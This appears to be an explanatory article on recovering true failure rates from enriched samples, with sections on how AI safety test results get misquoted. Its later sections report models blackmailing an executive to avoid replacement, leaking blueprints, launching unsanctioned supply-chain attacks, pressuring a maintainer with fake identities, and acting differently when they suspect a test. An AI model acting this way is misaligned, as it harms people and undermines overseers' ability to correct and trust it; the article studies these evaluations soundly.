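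Fiedler advises evaluators to report recall + specificity − 1, the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula, and to trust corrected results less when this value is low. It was 0.09 for the grader's judgements of Gemma 3. But a high value does not guarantee an accurate corrected rate when failures are rare. The example grader has a value of 0.94, and an error of 0.1 percentage points in its specificity can still make the corrected base rate negative.

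## How to recover a base rate from an enriched sample

To recover a base rate from an enriched sample, an evaluator needs information from outside the sample, even with a perfect grader. A fresh representative sample would supply it, and calibration on past production rates can help. Evaluators who have neither can sometimes use recorded sampling probabilities or an estimate of the base rate from another source. If they can run a modified copy of the model, they can also make failures more common in the copy and calculate the original rate from the result.

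### Weighting by the sampling probability

A unit with a 1% chance of entering the sample stands for 100 units of the population, so the evaluator can count it 100 times. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. If unit i has sampling probability πᵢ, and yᵢ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimated base rate in a population of N units is

(1/N) × Σ yᵢ/πᵢ,

where the sum runs over the sample. The estimate is right on average because a failure enters a share πᵢ of all possible samples and counts 1/πᵢ times whenever it does.

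The table applies this to the earlier sample of 5,000 very long conversations (condition X) and 5,000 others.

| | Share of use | Sampling probability | Weight | Expected failures | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With X | 10% | 5% | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| Without X | 90% | 0.56% | 180 | 1.7 | 300 |

The unweighted failure rate is 0.117%. The weighted total is 500 failures in a million conversations, or 0.05%, the true base rate. Multiplying each regime's failure rate by its share of use and adding the results gives the same answer, so besides those rates the evaluator needs only the shares, 10% and 90%.

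Weighting is less useful for the sample of 500 failures and 500 non-failures. Weighting each failure by 1 and each non-failure by 1,999 gives a base rate of 0.05%, but an evaluator who knows these weights already knows how many failures the population contains. The weights still help estimate failure rates within a group. The sample's long conversations include 200 failures and 50 non-failures, so their estimated failure rate is 200/(200 + 50 × 1,999), or about 0.2%.

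Enrichment can make the weighted estimate less precise. Sampling 5,000 conversations from each regime gives a standard error of 0.024 percentage points, compared with 0.022 for a representative sample of 10,000. The most precise design samples each regime in proportion to its share of use times the standard deviation of its outcomes. In this example, about 21% of the sample would come from long conversations, and the standard error would fall only to 0.021.

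*Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation* (Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues, 2025) reports this trade-off for DistilBERT, a small model that labels text as positive or negative. The researchers drew samples of 200 from 1,821 examples, of which the model got 7.75% wrong. Simple random samples contained about 17 errors, while samples that favoured examples the model was unsure about contained about 85. The researchers could correct for this selection because they had set the probabilities themselves. But simple random sampling was among the better methods for estimating accuracy, and stratified sampling, which found many errors, often did worse.

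### A weighted sample of translations

*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (Metzger, 2026) provides a real sample with known selection probabilities. Three language models each translated 15,493 passages of Buddhist scripture from Pali, an ancient Indian language. Metzger ranked the 46,479 translations by predicted risk, took all of the 500 riskiest, and drew 500 from each of five lower-risk groups. A panel of three other language models, which could consult a human translation, then checked the sampled translations for major errors, such as a reversed meaning or a missing essential phrase.

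| Risk group | Translations | Sampled | Major errors found | Weight | Estimated major errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 500 | 500 | 500 | 140 | 1 | 140 |
| Rest of top 20% | 8,796 | 500 | 23 | 17.6 | 405 |
| 20–40% | 9,296 | 500 | 17 | 18.6 | 316 |
| 40–60% | 9,296 | 500 | 7 | 18.6 | 130 |
| 60–80% | 9,296 | 500 | 11 | 18.6 | 205 |
| Bottom 20% | 9,295 | 500 | 9 | 18.6 | 167 |
| All | 46,479 | 3,000 | 207 | | 1,363 |

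The raw rate of major errors in the sample is 6.9%, which Metzger warns is not the rate in the corpus. The weighted estimate for the corpus is 2.9% (95% confidence interval 2.3% to 3.5%). The riskiest 500 translations contain two-thirds of the errors in the sample but only about a tenth of the estimated errors in the corpus.

Other figures need weighting too. Suppose a scholar plans to check the riskiest 20% of the translations. That group contains 79% of the major errors in the unweighted sample but an estimated 40% of those in the corpus, so the unweighted figure would make the plan look about twice as effective as it is.

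A representative sample of 3,000 would have given a confidence interval of about the same width but only about 88 major errors to study, fewer than half as many as Metzger obtained. The weights correct only for how the sample was selected, so any mistakes by the panel still affect the 2.9% estimate.

### Using a base rate from another source

Sometimes the base rate is available but the details of each case take a lot of work to collect. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, use the example of wars. Their data contain 303,814 entries, each for a pair of countries in one year since the Second World War, and in 1,042 of them (0.34%) the pair was at war. Historians have already counted the wars, so a researcher studying a new cause of war can collect information on all the wars and a small random sample of the peaceful pairs.

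A logistic regression on such a sample gets the intercept wrong, as explained earlier, but the known base rate is enough to repair it. If τ is the base rate and ȳ is the share of failures in the sample, the researcher subtracts

ln[((1 − τ)/τ) × (ȳ/(1 − ȳ))]

from the estimated intercept. In the invented example, this is the same shift of 7.6 as before. The regression has not discovered the base rate, but it can now give a failure rate for every combination of conditions.

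The alternative is to weight each failure by τ/ȳ and each non-failure by (1 − τ)/(1 − ȳ) before fitting the regression. King and Zeng prefer this in most cases because it is less affected when the model is wrong, though it needs special standard errors. In the earlier example of a regression that wrongly assumed a steady effect of length, weighting would bring the odds ratio per step from 2.2 back to the population's 2.6. The model would still be wrong, but the result would match that of fitting it to the whole population.

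The evaluator can also estimate the base rate from a representative sample, recording only whether each conversation failed, and use the enriched sample to study the conditions of failure. Both corrections require random draws from the failures and the non-failures, so neither removes the bias from users reporting some kinds of failure more readily than others.

King and Zeng show that logistic regression tends to underestimate the probability of a rare event when the sample contains few cases of it, even if the sample is representative. By their rough formula for a simple model, five failures in 10,000 conversations would make the intercept about 0.1 too low and therefore the predicted failure rates about 10% too low.

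### When only a range is known

An evaluator may know only that the base rate lies between two values. King and Zeng (2002), in *Estimating risk and rate levels, ratios and differences in case-control studies*, calculate the quantities of interest at both ends of the range and report them as bounds. The risk difference also needs to be checked within the range because it can peak there.

King and Zeng build on work by Manski, who asked what an investigator can learn from a case-control study without knowing the base rate. If the odds ratio (OR) is above 1, it is an upper limit on the risk ratio, as in the earlier example. The risk difference must then lie between 0 and (√OR − 1)/(√OR + 1), a formula that King and Zeng simplified from Manski's. The table applies these results to the invented sample, where the odds ratio is 6.

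| What the evaluator knows about the base rate | Failure rate with X | Risk ratio | Risk difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% to 100% | 1 to 6 | 0 to 42 points |
| Between 0.01% and 1% | 0.04% to 3.9% | 5.8 to 6.0 | 0.03 to 3.2 points |
| Exactly 0.05% | 0.2% | 6.0 | 0.17 points |

A range spanning a factor of 100 almost determines the risk ratio but leaves the failure rate and the risk difference uncertain by a factor of nearly 100.

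Like the risk ratio, an average across different kinds of conversation depends on the base rate. Coston and Kennedy derive a geometric average of odds ratios that weights the failures by the base rate and the non-failures by one minus the base rate. When failures are rare, nearly all the weight falls on the non-failures, so a rough range for the base rate is usually enough.

King and Zeng also reanalysed a study of 350 HIV patients with bacterial pneumonia and 700 without it. The original study had reported only odds ratios. Earlier research suggested that between 9.7% and 29% of people with HIV develop bacterial pneumonia. Using that range, King and Zeng estimated a risk of 13% to 47% for smokers and 5% to 26% for non-smokers, and found that smoking was associated with an increase of 5 to 27 percentage points. The intervals are wide because they cover both sampling error and uncertainty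 about the base rate.

A single best guess at the base rate would give narrower intervals, but collecting more cases and controls would never correct a bad guess.

### Sampling from a less safe model

Importance sampling applies the same kind of weighting to a model's replies. The evaluator takes replies from a modified version of the model that fails more often, and gives each failure the weight

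(probability of the reply under the original model) / (probability of the reply under the modified model).

A language model assigns a probability to each token (piece of text) as it writes, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole reply. The evaluator can therefore calculate the weights instead of relying on records of how someone collected the data.

Suppose 100 of 500 replies from the modified model are failures, and each failure is 2,000 times as likely under the modified model as under the original. The estimated failure rate of the original model is 100 × (1/2,000)/500, or 0.01%. At that rate, 500 replies from the original model would contain 0.05 failures on average.

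Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, create the modified model by activation steering. They record the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, take the average difference, and add it to that activity while the model writes. If they steered too strongly, the model would mostly write replies that the original hardly ever writes, which would make the estimates erratic. To avoid this, they tune the strength of the steering, mix in some of the original model's probabilities, and can let the original model finish a reply that the steered model began.

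The study tested five models on 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one reply to each request, always choosing the most probable next token, 1.6% of the replies were harmful. When it gave 10,000 varied replies to each, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful reply. Importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies than ordinary sampling to give similar estimates, and could estimate probabilities of around 0.01% from 500 replies.

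An unreliable grader can still ruin such an estimate. In the 500-reply example, suppose the grader flags one harmless reply that is equally likely under both models. That reply has a weight of 1, so it adds 1/500, or 0.2%, to an estimate that should be 0.01%. Evaluators should therefore hand-check the flagged replies with the largest weights.

### Extrapolating from amplified failures

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) measures failures that fine-tuning, a further round of training, has made rare. In one test, Qwen3-8B completes a function that compares two secret codes. A secure comparison takes the same time whatever the codes contain. An ordinary equality test counts as a failure because its running time can leak information about the codes.

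The method has three steps:

1. Amplify the failure. The researchers measure how fine-tuning changed the probability of each token and reverse the change, going past the base model to make failures common. A setting α controls the amount: −1 gives the fine-tuned model, 0 the base model, and higher values the amplified versions.
2. Locate a good setting. They generate a small batch of ungraded replies at each of several settings and measure how far each version has moved from the base model. This lets them pick a setting at which failures should be common but not yet close to universal.
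3. Estimate the original rate. They grade one batch of replies at that setting and extrapolate back to the base and fine-tuned models.

In the test with the secret codes, they chose α = 4.5, where 124 of 1,024 replies failed (12.1%). Extrapolation also requires knowing how fast the failure rate changes with α. The token probabilities show how much more likely each failing reply becomes as α rises, and the average over the failing replies is the slope s of the logarithm of the failure rate. If the slope stays constant,

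ln(fine-tuned rate) = ln(amplified rate) − 5.5s,

because the fine-tuned model is 5.5 units of α away.

A small error in the slope greatly changes the estimated rate over that distance. Raising s from 1.5 to 1.7 would lower the estimate from 0.0032% to 0.0011%, or by about two-thirds.

The researchers compared the method with direct counts for 41 pairs of coding task and model. The extrapolated rate was within a factor of three of the direct count in 37 of them, and the typical error was a factor of about 1.4. They also calculated an importance-sampling estimate from each graded batch, but only as a cross-check. The method worked for failure rates as low as about 0.001%, where direct counting can take hundreds of thousands of replies.

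These are good results for such a long extrapolation, but they come from one fairly small model writing short pieces of code. The comparison also included only cases in which direct counting had found at least five failures, so it doesn't cover rarer failures, where evaluators need the method most.

### From a prompt to a population

Both methods estimate how often a model fails when it answers a given prompt many times. That rate is a base rate for deployment only if the prompts are representative of what users send. As with regimes, the evaluator still needs data on users to know how much to weight each prompt.

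Small changes in wording can greatly change a model's chance of answering harmfully. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the model Phi-4's estimated chance of answering harmfully was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the riskiest rewording. An evaluator who measured only the original wording, however precisely, would have learned little about how Phi-4 responds to users who ask the same thing in their own words.

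The prompts in these experiments were enriched too. Angell and colleagues needed prompts that drew out bad behaviour often enough to check their estimates, and they suggest measuring failure rates on ordinary prompts as future work.

An evaluator could apply importance sampling to a representative set of prompts and average the results to estimate the base rate. But this would not help if the dangerous prompts were rare. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 makes the model fail half the time, and no other prompt ever does. The base rate is 0.005%. About 90% of representative samples of 1,000 prompts would contain no dangerous prompt, and sampling more replies to the harmless ones would not reveal any failures.

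### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Dangerous prompts are rare, so Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the riskiest ones in a test. For each prompt, they estimate the probability that the model produces a target behaviour, then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of prompts.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts typically has a failure probability p of one in a million, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a p of one in 10,000. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the riskiest of 10,000 will have a failure probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7%. Jones and colleagues fit this kind of curve to the ten riskiest prompts in a test, and argue from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, that the trend should continue.

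The test prompts were requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When the method used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across tests of the riskiest prompt, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

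The forecasts cover the riskiest prompt, the share of prompts above some level of risk, and the chance of at least one failure in a deployment of a given size. None of these is a base rate, but the last can be converted into one. If a model replies once to each of n independently drawn prompts, and the probability of at least one failure is A, the average failure rate is 1 − (1 − A)^(1/n). For example, a 40% chance of a failure in 10,000 prompts implies a base rate of about 0.005%. This estimate would be rough, because forecasts of A made from 1,000 prompts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

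The method also assumes that the test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues had a language model write both, so the assumption held in their misuse experiments. For real deployments, they suggest taking test prompts from past conversations or a small trial release, but acknowledge that attackers may adapt. If an evaluator starts with an enriched set of prompts, the forecast will describe a larger set enriched in the same way.

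### When the distribution of inputs is known or modelled

Importance sampling can also correct for how inputs were selected, provided the evaluator knows how likely each input is in the target population. Wu and Hilton (2024) met this condition in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* by drawing inputs from distributions they had specified exactly. They gave very small language models random strings of tokens, such as unconnected English words, and tried to estimate how often a given token would be the model's top prediction. The true probabilities, which they measured with about four billion samples, lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

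Ordinary sampling would almost never find such an event in only about 65,000 runs of the model. Wu and Hilton therefore searched for inputs that made the token more likely and weighted them to match the original distribution. This worked better than fitting a curve to the model's internal activity and extrapolating, and both methods worked better than ordinary sampling.

Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that for the rarest tokens the search often finds no suitable input, so the estimate is zero. They divide a rare event into stages and multiply the stages' probabilities. Nine stages with a 10% chance each give one in a billion. Their method uses a statistical model of the language model's internal activity, so its accuracy depends on how well that statistical model fits. An older method that tended to overestimate did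 better when they penalised underestimates heavily, as a safety auditor might want.

Engineers can sometimes model the inputs to a system, although nobody can write down the exact distribution of real users' prompts. Suppose a company tests a self-driving car in simulation. In its model of ordinary traffic, another driver cuts in dangerously at one merge in 10,000, and the company raises this to one in ten. About 1,000 of 10,000 simulated merges then include a dangerous cut-in. If 50 of those end in a crash, each crash gets a weight of 0.0001/0.1, or 0.001, and the estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.001 / 10,000, or 5 per million merges.

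This estimate depends on the accuracy of the traffic model. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the model assumes, the true rate is 10 per million, and running more simulated merges would not reveal the error. The company would have to check the model against recordings of real traffic. An evaluator who models how chatbot users behave has the same problem, and it is probably worse because conversations vary in more ways than merges do.

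### Units with no chance of selection

Weighting cannot correct for units that had no chance of entering the sample, because there are no observations of them to weight. In the Pali study, Metzger removed 41% of the 26,165 passages before translation, mostly because they were very short or lacked a complete English version. The 2.9% major-error rate therefore applies only to translations of the remaining passages. The rate for the full collection would be 1.7% if no translation of a removed passage contained a major error, and 42.5% if every one did. The true figure is probably much nearer the lower end, but the sample does not show this.

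Importance sampling similarly requires that the modified model be able to produce every failing reply the original can. Angell and colleagues can guarantee this by mixing some of the original model's probabilities into the modified model's. Evaluators who sample from logs can likewise give every conversation at least a small chance of selection, including those that look safe, although a conversation with a small chance gets a large weight if it is selected.

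### Estimates that depend on a few large weights

Suppose a classifier ranks the million invented conversations by risk, and the top 10,000 contain 300 of the 500 failures. An evaluator grades 1,000 conversations from the top 10,000 and 4,000 from the other 990,000. Each failure from the top group has a weight of 10, and each failure from the rest about 248.

The weighted estimate is correct on average, and it is more precise than one from a representative sample of 5,000. But about 45% of enriched samples like this one would contain no failures from the lower-risk group. The estimate would then be around 300 per million, and the usual confidence interval would run from about 190 to 410, excluding the true value of 500. A single failure in the lower-risk group would raise the estimate by almost 250 per million.

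An evaluator who finds no failures in the lower-risk group should therefore include an upper limit on that group's failure rate. By the 3/n rule, 4,000 conversations without a failure are compatible with a rate of up to 0.075%, or about 740 further failures among the group's 990,000 conversations.

Importance sampling of replies can go wrong in the same way when a failure takes several forms. Reichherzer and colleagues found this when they moved from short expressions to whole functions. The table gives five of their 12 results for whole functions. Each estimate is divided by the rate from direct counting, so 1 means the two match. Overlap is the share of the directly counted failures whose exact code also appeared among the amplified failures.

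| Coding task and training step | Direct failure rate | Extrapolation | Importance sampling | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 329, step 10 | 0.012% | 1.3 | 0.013 | 0% |
| Task 502, step 8 | 0.010% | 0.86 | 11 | 0% |
| Task 502, step 9 | 0.008% | 0.12 | 0.041 | 12% |
| Task 329, step 7 | 0.39% | 5.0 | 1.3 | 90% |
| Task 400, step 10 | 0.019% | 1.9 | 1.1 | 97% |

For task 329 at step 10, the amplified model did not write the kinds of failure that the fine-tuned model produces, and importance sampling gave a rate almost 80 times too low. For task 502 at step 8, one rare failure with a very large weight made the estimate 11 times too high. When the overlap was high, importance sampling was accurate and sometimes much better than extrapolation.

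An evaluator cannot calculate the overlap without the direct counts that these methods are meant to replace, but can report how much of the estimate comes from the largest weight. If one reply supplies most of the estimate, another batch could easily give a very different estimate. This check would catch an overestimate like the one for task 502 at step 8, but not an underestimate caused by an important kind of failure never appearing in the batch.

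Extrapolation and importance sampling rely on different assumptions, so a large gap between their estimates is a warning that at least one may be wrong. A small gap is weaker evidence that both are right, because both can be too low. For task 502 at step 9, the estimates differed by a factor of about three, but the one from extrapolation was about eight times too low and the one from importance sampling was about 24 times too low.

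## Quoting enriched failure rates and stating their limits

Most people who hear about a safety evaluation see only a percentage and a few words about the test, not the sampling probabilities or weights. Chouldechova and colleagues separate descriptive statements, which report what happened in a study, from inferential claims about a wider population and evaluative claims that one thing is better than another. "The model failed in 20% of test runs" is descriptive, but both journalists and evaluators slip from it to the similar-looking "The model fails 20% of the time," which is inferential. An enriched sample does not support that second claim, because the evaluator decided how common the risky situations would be.

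### Blackmail in a fictional company

In 2025, Anthropic published a study of what it calls agentic misalignment, in which a model deliberately chooses a harmful action to reach a goal. In the main experiment, a model managing a fictional company's email reads that an executive named Kyle is having an affair and is about to replace it with a model that has different goals. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96 of 100 runs.

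Anthropic disclosed that its researchers had repeatedly revised this scenario's prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. They also closed off the alternatives, for instance by implying that employees had already failed to change Kyle's mind and that the board was out of reach. When they removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, no model attempted blackmail. Anthropic knew of no such behaviour in real use and thought its exact scenarios were unlikely to occur.

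The 96% is therefore a rate for one carefully tuned prompt. The table shows how six of the 16 models did in that test and two others. In the espionage test, the model can leak defence blueprints to a competitor whose goals match the model's.

| Model | Blackmail, with threat and goal conflict | Blackmail, with threat only | Espionage, with goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
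| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

Ranking developers by the first column would put GPT-4.1 level with DeepSeek-R1 and well ahead of Claude Opus 4. But the second column separates GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 completely, and GPT-4.1 does worst of the six models in the third. A small addition to the prompt raised Llama 4 Maverick's rate from zero to 12%. Anthropic noted that it had not searched for scenarios in which other companies' models would do worse than Claude.

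Some writers reported the result accurately. LawAI wrote that Claude Opus 4 tried blackmail 96% of the time when it had information that an AI with different goals would replace it, and added that models behaved this way at least when they had reason to think ethical strategies would fail. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, included part of the condition in the headline, which said the models' "goals or existence" were under threat, though the test that produced the 96% threatened both.

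Other coverage left out the lower results. VentureBeat gave the range as 65% to 96%, which omits five models that attempted blackmail less often. Dataconomy (2025) described DeepSeek-R1's 79% as the lowest rate of the models tested, although seven had lower rates. Anthropic's presentation may have contributed to this mistake, because the first chart on its page shows only five models, all at 79% or above, and refers readers to a later chart for the rest. Selecting those five models enriched the results a second time, after the choice of scenario had already enriched them.

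Smith's *Anthropic Study*, an article labelled as AI-generated, reports in its headline that "96% of AI Models" chose blackmail, but the 96% was the share of one model's runs in which it chose blackmail. The article also attributes the figure to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose rate was 86%.

A failure rate can be quoted without the condition under which it was measured. An earlier test of Claude Opus 4 had produced a blackmail rate of 84%. As Fortune (2025) explained, the scenario left the model only two real options, to accept replacement or to attempt blackmail. In summarising the critics' view, Improve the News' *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 Found to Blackmail Developers in Tests* says that the system resorted to blackmail "84% of the time to avoid being shut down". That wording omits the restriction to two options, so it would be a claim about shutdowns in general.

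### Five rates for one model

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured several quite different rates for much the same behaviour in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model, when placed in simulated hacking tests, would attack open-source projects outside the test by slipping malicious code into software the target might use. In these simulations, earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident.

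OpenAI published results from an early version of the test in Astra's system card on September 3, 2026. AISI published results from a revised version later that month.

| Version of the test | Runs with an attack | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 60 of 499 | 12% |
| Early version, internet access more explicitly ruled out | 2 of 500 | 0.4% |
| Revised version, all scenarios | not stated as a count | 29% |
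| Revised version, ten scenarios that had drawn out the most misbehaviour | 26 of 50 | 52% |
| The same ten, with a sentence ruling out any target not listed | 4 of 49 | 8% |

AISI changed the test between the 12% result at the start of September and the 29% result at the end, mainly to make the simulation more realistic, and the system card is less precise about which actions it counts. The increase therefore doesn't show that Astra had become more dangerous. None of the five rates is a base rate, because a language model wrote the 100 scenarios after AISI had told it what kinds of situation were likely to draw out such attacks, so the scenarios have no sampling probabilities.

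Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reported the most important limits: the tests were simulations, AISI had switched off the safeguards meant to block such attacks, and Astra might have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. The headline is accurate, since Astra did sometimes attack despite an explicit prohibition, but readers could mistake the main figure, 29.2%, for the rate at which it did so. In the runs behind that figure, the instructions listed the networks Astra could attack, which did not include the internet, but did not explicitly forbid attacking anything else. When AISI added a sentence that did, the rate in the ten worst scenarios fell from 52% to 8%.

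AISI also found that Astra attacked far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, which did so in 6% of runs. OpenAI's hacking test, described earlier, ranked the two models in the opposite order, although it also used hard problems with a tempting target out of bounds. A reporter who saw only one of these results could write that OpenAI's newest model was much safer than the last, or much more dangerous, depending on the test. In the replayed staff tasks, Astra received about half as many serious flags as Sol. Those tasks are better evidence about ordinary coding work at OpenAI, but they reveal little about how either model behaves in a difficult hacking test.

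### Chatbots and false claims

Evaluators can also drop the condition themselves. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, regularly tests whether chatbots repeat false claims. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier.

According to TechBriefly (2025), researchers put ten false claims to the chatbots in three styles, including a neutral question and a leading one that assumed the claim was true. The claims came from NewsGuard's database of provably false statements. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) described them as covering controversial topics and subjects that people often target with malicious falsehoods. The 35% is therefore a rate for questions about known falsehoods, and some of those questions were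 worded to mislead.

NewsGuard sometimes stated the conditions behind its figure fairly clearly. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (2025) quotes a version that mentions both the controversial topics and the database. But NewsGuard also summarised its main finding as the top models spreading false claims "35 percent of the time", without stating any condition. Euronews (2025) reported the result as one in three AI answers being false, which would cover answers on any subject, including recipes and spreadsheets.

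Another problem with the year-on-year comparison is that the chatbots declined to answer 31% of the prompts in August 2024 but none in August 2025. Among the prompts they did answer, the share of false responses rose from about 26% (18/69) to 35%, which is well short of double. NewsGuard also publishes a "fail rate" that counts both false claims and non-responses, and this improved from 49% to 35%. NewsGuard named the drop in non-responses as a key factor in the rise in false responses.

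The choice of claims may affect the failure rate as much as the chatbots do. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) found false claims in 20% of responses from 11 chatbots, a month before the 35%. The rate rose almost as much in that month as it had in the year. A different set of news stories seems a likelier explanation than changes in the chatbots. Each of the ten claims in a test accounts for a tenth of the prompts, so one especially convincing falsehood can move the overall rate by several points.

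Rates for a single developer are just as sensitive to the choice of test questions. Euronews reported that the French company Mistral had a failure rate of 37% in both of NewsGuard's August tests. In a separate test on false claims about France and its president, its rate was 58% in English and 31% in French. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that chatbots did surprisingly well on 30 new questions based on false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. That is good news about those narratives, but it does not show that the decline reported in 2025 happened or that it has since reversed.

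Failure rates from samples of ordinary questions can also be quoted too broadly. The European Broadcasting Union asked chatbots 30 core questions about current events, and heise online's *European Broadcasting Union* reports that 45% of more than 3,000 answers had at least one significant problem that could mislead a reader. Josh Bersin's *BBC Finds That 45% of AI Queries Produce Erroneous Answers* applies this figure to all queries in its headline, although its text refers to news queries.

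### Counting victims and comparing with older tests

Multiplying an enriched failure rate by the amount of traffic can give an estimate of the number of victims that is far off. Applying GPT-5.5's 17.8% failure rate on the challenging harassment prompts to a million turns of ordinary use would give 178,000 violations, while the rate OpenAI estimated from representative prompts gives about 560. Even the lower figure counts turns, not people harmed, and OpenAI expected the real rate to be lower because the estimate excludes safeguards that operate outside the model.

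For the blackmail study, it makes even less sense to multiply the 96% rate by the number of companies that use Claude. The number of executives at risk depends on how many of those companies give a model access to their email, tell it to pursue a goal that conflicts with their own, let it learn that it will be replaced, and leave it with a compromising secret and no other way to avoid replacement.

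A harder test can also make a model look less safe. Evaluators usually replace a test when models have nearly mastered it, so the first scores on the new one are bound to be lower. OpenAI did this with its disallowed content tests, and again with its jailbreak test before releasing GPT-5.4. Someone who compared near-perfect scores on the old content test with GPT-5.1's 70.6% for harassment on the new one would think safety had collapsed.

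Comparing models on the same test shows whether compliance has declined. On the new harassment prompts, GPT-5.1 complied with the policy 70.6% of the time, GPT-5.2 81.0%, GPT-5.4 79.0% and GPT-5.5 82.2%, so there was no overall decline. OpenAI reruns earlier models for these tables and warns readers not to compare the scores with those in older system cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change.

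### Dismissing a failure because the test was contrived

A failure still matters even if the evaluator went looking for it. If a developer claims that its training prevents a model from blackmailing anyone, a single run in which the model blackmails someone refutes the claim, whatever the base rate. Fortune called the test of Claude Opus 4 fictional and highly contrived, but treated it as real evidence of how the model can behave. In Live Science's *Threaten an AI chatbot and it will lie*, a professor at UC San Diego said that Anthropic's larger study might seem contrived but that the risks were real.

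Contrived tests are also good at revealing the conditions of failure, because the evaluator can change one thing at a time. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 eight goals in the espionage test. The model leaked the blueprints in 84% of runs when its goal was individual autonomy and in 2% when its goal was to put ethical principles first. AISI's added sentence cut attacks by more than four-fifths in the scenarios where Astra had behaved worst. An evaluator who writes instructions for hacking agents can use that finding without knowing how often such agents misbehave.

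Artificiality in a test is a reason to be unsure about the failure rate, but not to assume, as critics often do, that the rate is lower in real use. In one version of the blackmail test, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. The model attempted blackmail in 55.1% of runs when it concluded that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% when it concluded that it was in an evaluation. If its stated conclusions reflect what drove its behaviour, which Anthropic could not establish, a less artificial test might have produced more blackmail. With Astra, AISI suspected that artificiality had instead raised the rate, because the model sometimes justified an attack by reasoning that the target was simulated.

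AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes similar misconduct in July 2026. In ten of 122 runs of a hacking challenge with live internet access, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

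Ten out of 122 runs is 8%, but that figure means very little as a rate. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs and only 43 of the 122, so its rate was 21%. Some agents used accounts and files that earlier agents had left behind, so the runs were not independent. In other runs, a mistake in the prompt made the challenge look impossible to solve by legitimate means. AISI said it could not yet tell how likely such behaviour was elsewhere, but that the behaviour was "possible, sustained, and new; that alone warrants attention". This is a sound defence of an enriched result because it rests on what happened in the runs and does not depend on how many there were.

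When the possible harm is severe, the exact base rate may hardly affect what a developer should do. A failure that could kill thousands of people needs fixing whether it occurs once in ten million conversations or once in a billion. The developer needs to know that it can happen and what causes it, and a representative sample is unlikely to show either.

The base rate in ordinary traffic does not measure the risk from an adversary, who sends atypical prompts and can try again after failing. OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak test accounts for repeated attempts by counting a model as successful only if it resists all of a given number of them. In another OpenAI test, which hides malicious instructions in material that an agent reads, Astra raised the rate of resistance from 96.23% to 99.79%. If attempts were independent and equally likely to work, an attacker with 100 tries would have succeeded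 at least once 98% of the time before the improvement and 19% of the time after it. Attempts are probably not independent, but an average over single attempts still understates the risk from a persistent attacker.

This defence has limits. An extreme test shows that a failure is possible in that scenario, but someone still has to argue that a similar scenario could occur. The evaluator must also check that the behaviour is what it appears to be. In another test, Anthropic gave models the power to cancel an emergency alert and so let Kyle die. It excluded models that cancelled the alert more than 1% of the time when they had no reason to want him dead, because those models had probably misunderstood the situation.

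### How good the published caveats are

OpenAI's system cards include a plain caveat just before the scores: "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic." The caveat is correct, but it leaves out whether the rates are higher or lower than in ordinary use, and by how much. A reader might guess a factor of two or three, but the measured gaps for GPT-5.4 were mostly factors in the hundreds. The same passage describes the test conversations as "representative of challenging examples from production data", so a hurried reader could wrongly conclude that they represent ordinary use.

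The Astra card gives a better warning about its tests with teenage users. It explains that the tests focus on difficult cases and rare risks, so readers should not treat the results as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in typical use. The GPT-5.5 card also includes an estimate from representative prompts, in the section after the results on challenging prompts. This is more useful than a warning because readers can see the size of the gap. OpenAI adds that the estimate comes from an experimental method whose biases are sometimes significant.

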